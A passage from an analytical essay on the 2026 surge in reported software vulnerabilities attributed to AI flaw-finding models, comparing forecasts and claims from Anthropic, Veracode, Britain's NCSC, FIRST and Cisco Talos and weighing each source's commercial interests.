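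Anthropic gave no date for the end of the interim. It expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available soon, and they went on sale in June, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. It also expected many more patches soon, and these arrived, but new reports came in much faster. Anthropic's own figures show that the backlog was still growing more than five months into the interim.

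Anthropic sells the models that find flaws and a tool that helps fix them, so it gains if customers believe that the danger is real and that the tool works. Its statement that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models deserves more weight, because it was against Anthropic's interest.

### Veracode and the worried managers

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, is more pessimistic about new code and makes his case in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (2026). Veracode's evidence, reported by Constantin (2026) in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, is that models still pass only 56% of its security tests while AI writes half of all code.

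These two numbers do not show that the gap is widening, since Veracode has no human results for comparison. The better argument for a widening gap is that AI leads to more code, but in Demirer and colleagues' data, releases grew much less than commits. The gap also depends on how fast people fix flaws, which a test of new code does not measure. Veracode benefits commercially if companies believe the gap is growing.

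*Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a survey linked to Salt Security, another security vendor. Nearly all the security chiefs surveyed shared the worry about AI-written code, and about a third still relied on manual review before launch. The survey cannot show whether AI adds flaws faster than people remove them, because security chiefs have no special knowledge of flaws that nobody has found. The finding about manual review is more useful, because they know how their own teams work.

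Surveys are more reliable about what people do than about what they expect. DefectDojo cites a Black Duck survey of 831 engineers, 97% of whom already used AI coding assistants. Black Duck also sells code-scanning tools. Engineers know from experience whether they use an assistant, but the 97% figure does not show how much of their code the assistants wrote.

### Britain's cyber security agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has no product to sell, but an agency that issues warnings may face more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Its formal assessments, such as the forecast to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draw partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

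In April, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that would address decades of technical debt, work they had put off for short-term gain (*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*). The wave came, with Microsoft's monthly vulnerability advisories rising from an average of about 100 before June to 1,415 in October.

The agency also expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders, at least for now. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is plausible, because an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a defender whose agent crashes a server has caused an outage in their own systems.

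The best reply is Martin's observation that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. There had been some rise. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term.

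The NCSC's most specific forecast is that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). Even this forecast will be hard to check, because attacks seldom reveal which tools the attacker used. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December, after AI models broke into the Zero Energy test network, the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. That is far faster than the median patching time of 43 days that Verizon reports.

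### FIRST's forecast for 2026

Every February, FIRST, the association of security teams, publishes a forecast of the number of CVE records for the year, which anyone can check. The 2026 forecast had a median of 59,427 and a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST raised its central figure to about 66,000 on 15 June, according to moda's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026).

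DefectDojo's monthly counts, taken from a US government database, imply that the total passed the original median around the end of August and the revised figure in mid-September. September alone had 15,074 new records, compared with the 5,736 that Gamblin (2026) had projected in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*.

The error in the June figure is more instructive because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months earlier. In May, Gamblin, a co-author of FIRST's forecast, reached almost the same total by extrapolating from daily counts up to 30 April, when the catalogue contained few of the vulnerabilities the new models had found. Forecasts based on past counts work well while conditions stay similar, and FIRST's forecast for 2025 had an error of only 7.48%, according to DRJ's *FIRST releases 2026 vulnerability report projecting record breaking common vulnerabilities and exposures*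 (2026).

By the end of April, there were about 8% more records than the original forecast implied, so most of the surprise came later. APNIC and others reported that records were running 46% above that forecast, but Gamblin had compared them with a monthly forecast that added up to only 43,757 for the year, not the headline figure of 59,427. Spreading the headline figure over the months in the same proportions gives about 18,800 records by the end of April, and the actual number was 20,293.

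If records keep arriving at October's rate, the year will end at about 125,000, above the top of FIRST's range. A quieter December could bring the total within that range. FIRST's February forecast had a median of 51,018 for 2027, which would require the monthly rate to fall by about three-quarters from October's level.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would find and publish flaws. Neither their error nor the growth of the catalogue shows that developers are adding flaws faster.

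### The sceptics

In May, Gamblin argued that the rise in records was "not a vulnerability explosion". GitHub had published 4,313 records in four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by giving CVE numbers to advisories that already existed. That increase made up more than half of the catalogue's growth. Gamblin expected less than 1% of future records from GitHub and VulnCheck to need urgent action, meaning that the flaw was on CISA's list or had more than a 10% chance of exploitation according to a statistical model. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, also said in June that software was not suddenly less secure, according to SecurityBrief US.

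Better cataloguing does not explain why Microsoft's monthly advisories had risen about fourteenfold by October, though it was a good explanation in April. The stronger sceptical argument now is that most of the extra flaws are harmless in practice. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, showing that published flaws rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. By Talos's count, attackers had used only four of the 2,390 flaws in Microsoft's September and October releases.

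Talos explains that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they reuse them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, also considers the number of fixes misleading, since some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Talos has a commercial interest too, because it recommends Cisco products to protect customers until they can patch.

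Many organisations still have flaws from earlier years. In *The Vulnpocalypse*, Venables (2026) attributes the low number of attacks to attackers lacking the resources to exploit them all, and warns that this may change as attackers automate their work. If attackers were short of labour rather than flaws, the low share of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the rest are harmless.

### Where they disagree

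Practitioners disagree about how many flaws are left. Talos expects the surge to peak once AI has worked through the old code, the view behind the title of *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). It says that AI has so far found only known types of flaw, and compares the surge with the one in format string flaws, which researchers first recognised in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. DefectDojo, which is bringing a Mythos-based code analysis product to market, expects most of the surge to last because each new model makes searching cheaper.

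The comparison with format string flaws is weak because they were a single type of mistake, while AI tools find many types at once. Even so, the surge in format string flaws took five years to peak. In curl, many more finds followed a quiet August, which is another reason for caution. Talos's point that the old code is finite is stronger, but its forecast also depends on developers checking new code before release.

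Chismon expects attackers to benefit more for the next few years, and Anthropic expects defenders to benefit later, so they could both be right. Both expect a dangerous transition but don't say when it will end.

The experts say least about software without a maintainer. Anthropic supports a programme that helps open-source maintainers handle reports, and Talos says that large vendors can cope for now, but neither helps the owner of a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Schneier suggests letting customers, or their AI agents, patch the software themselves. That would require changes to software licences and raise questions of compatibility and liability, which he regards as policy matters that better technology cannot settle.
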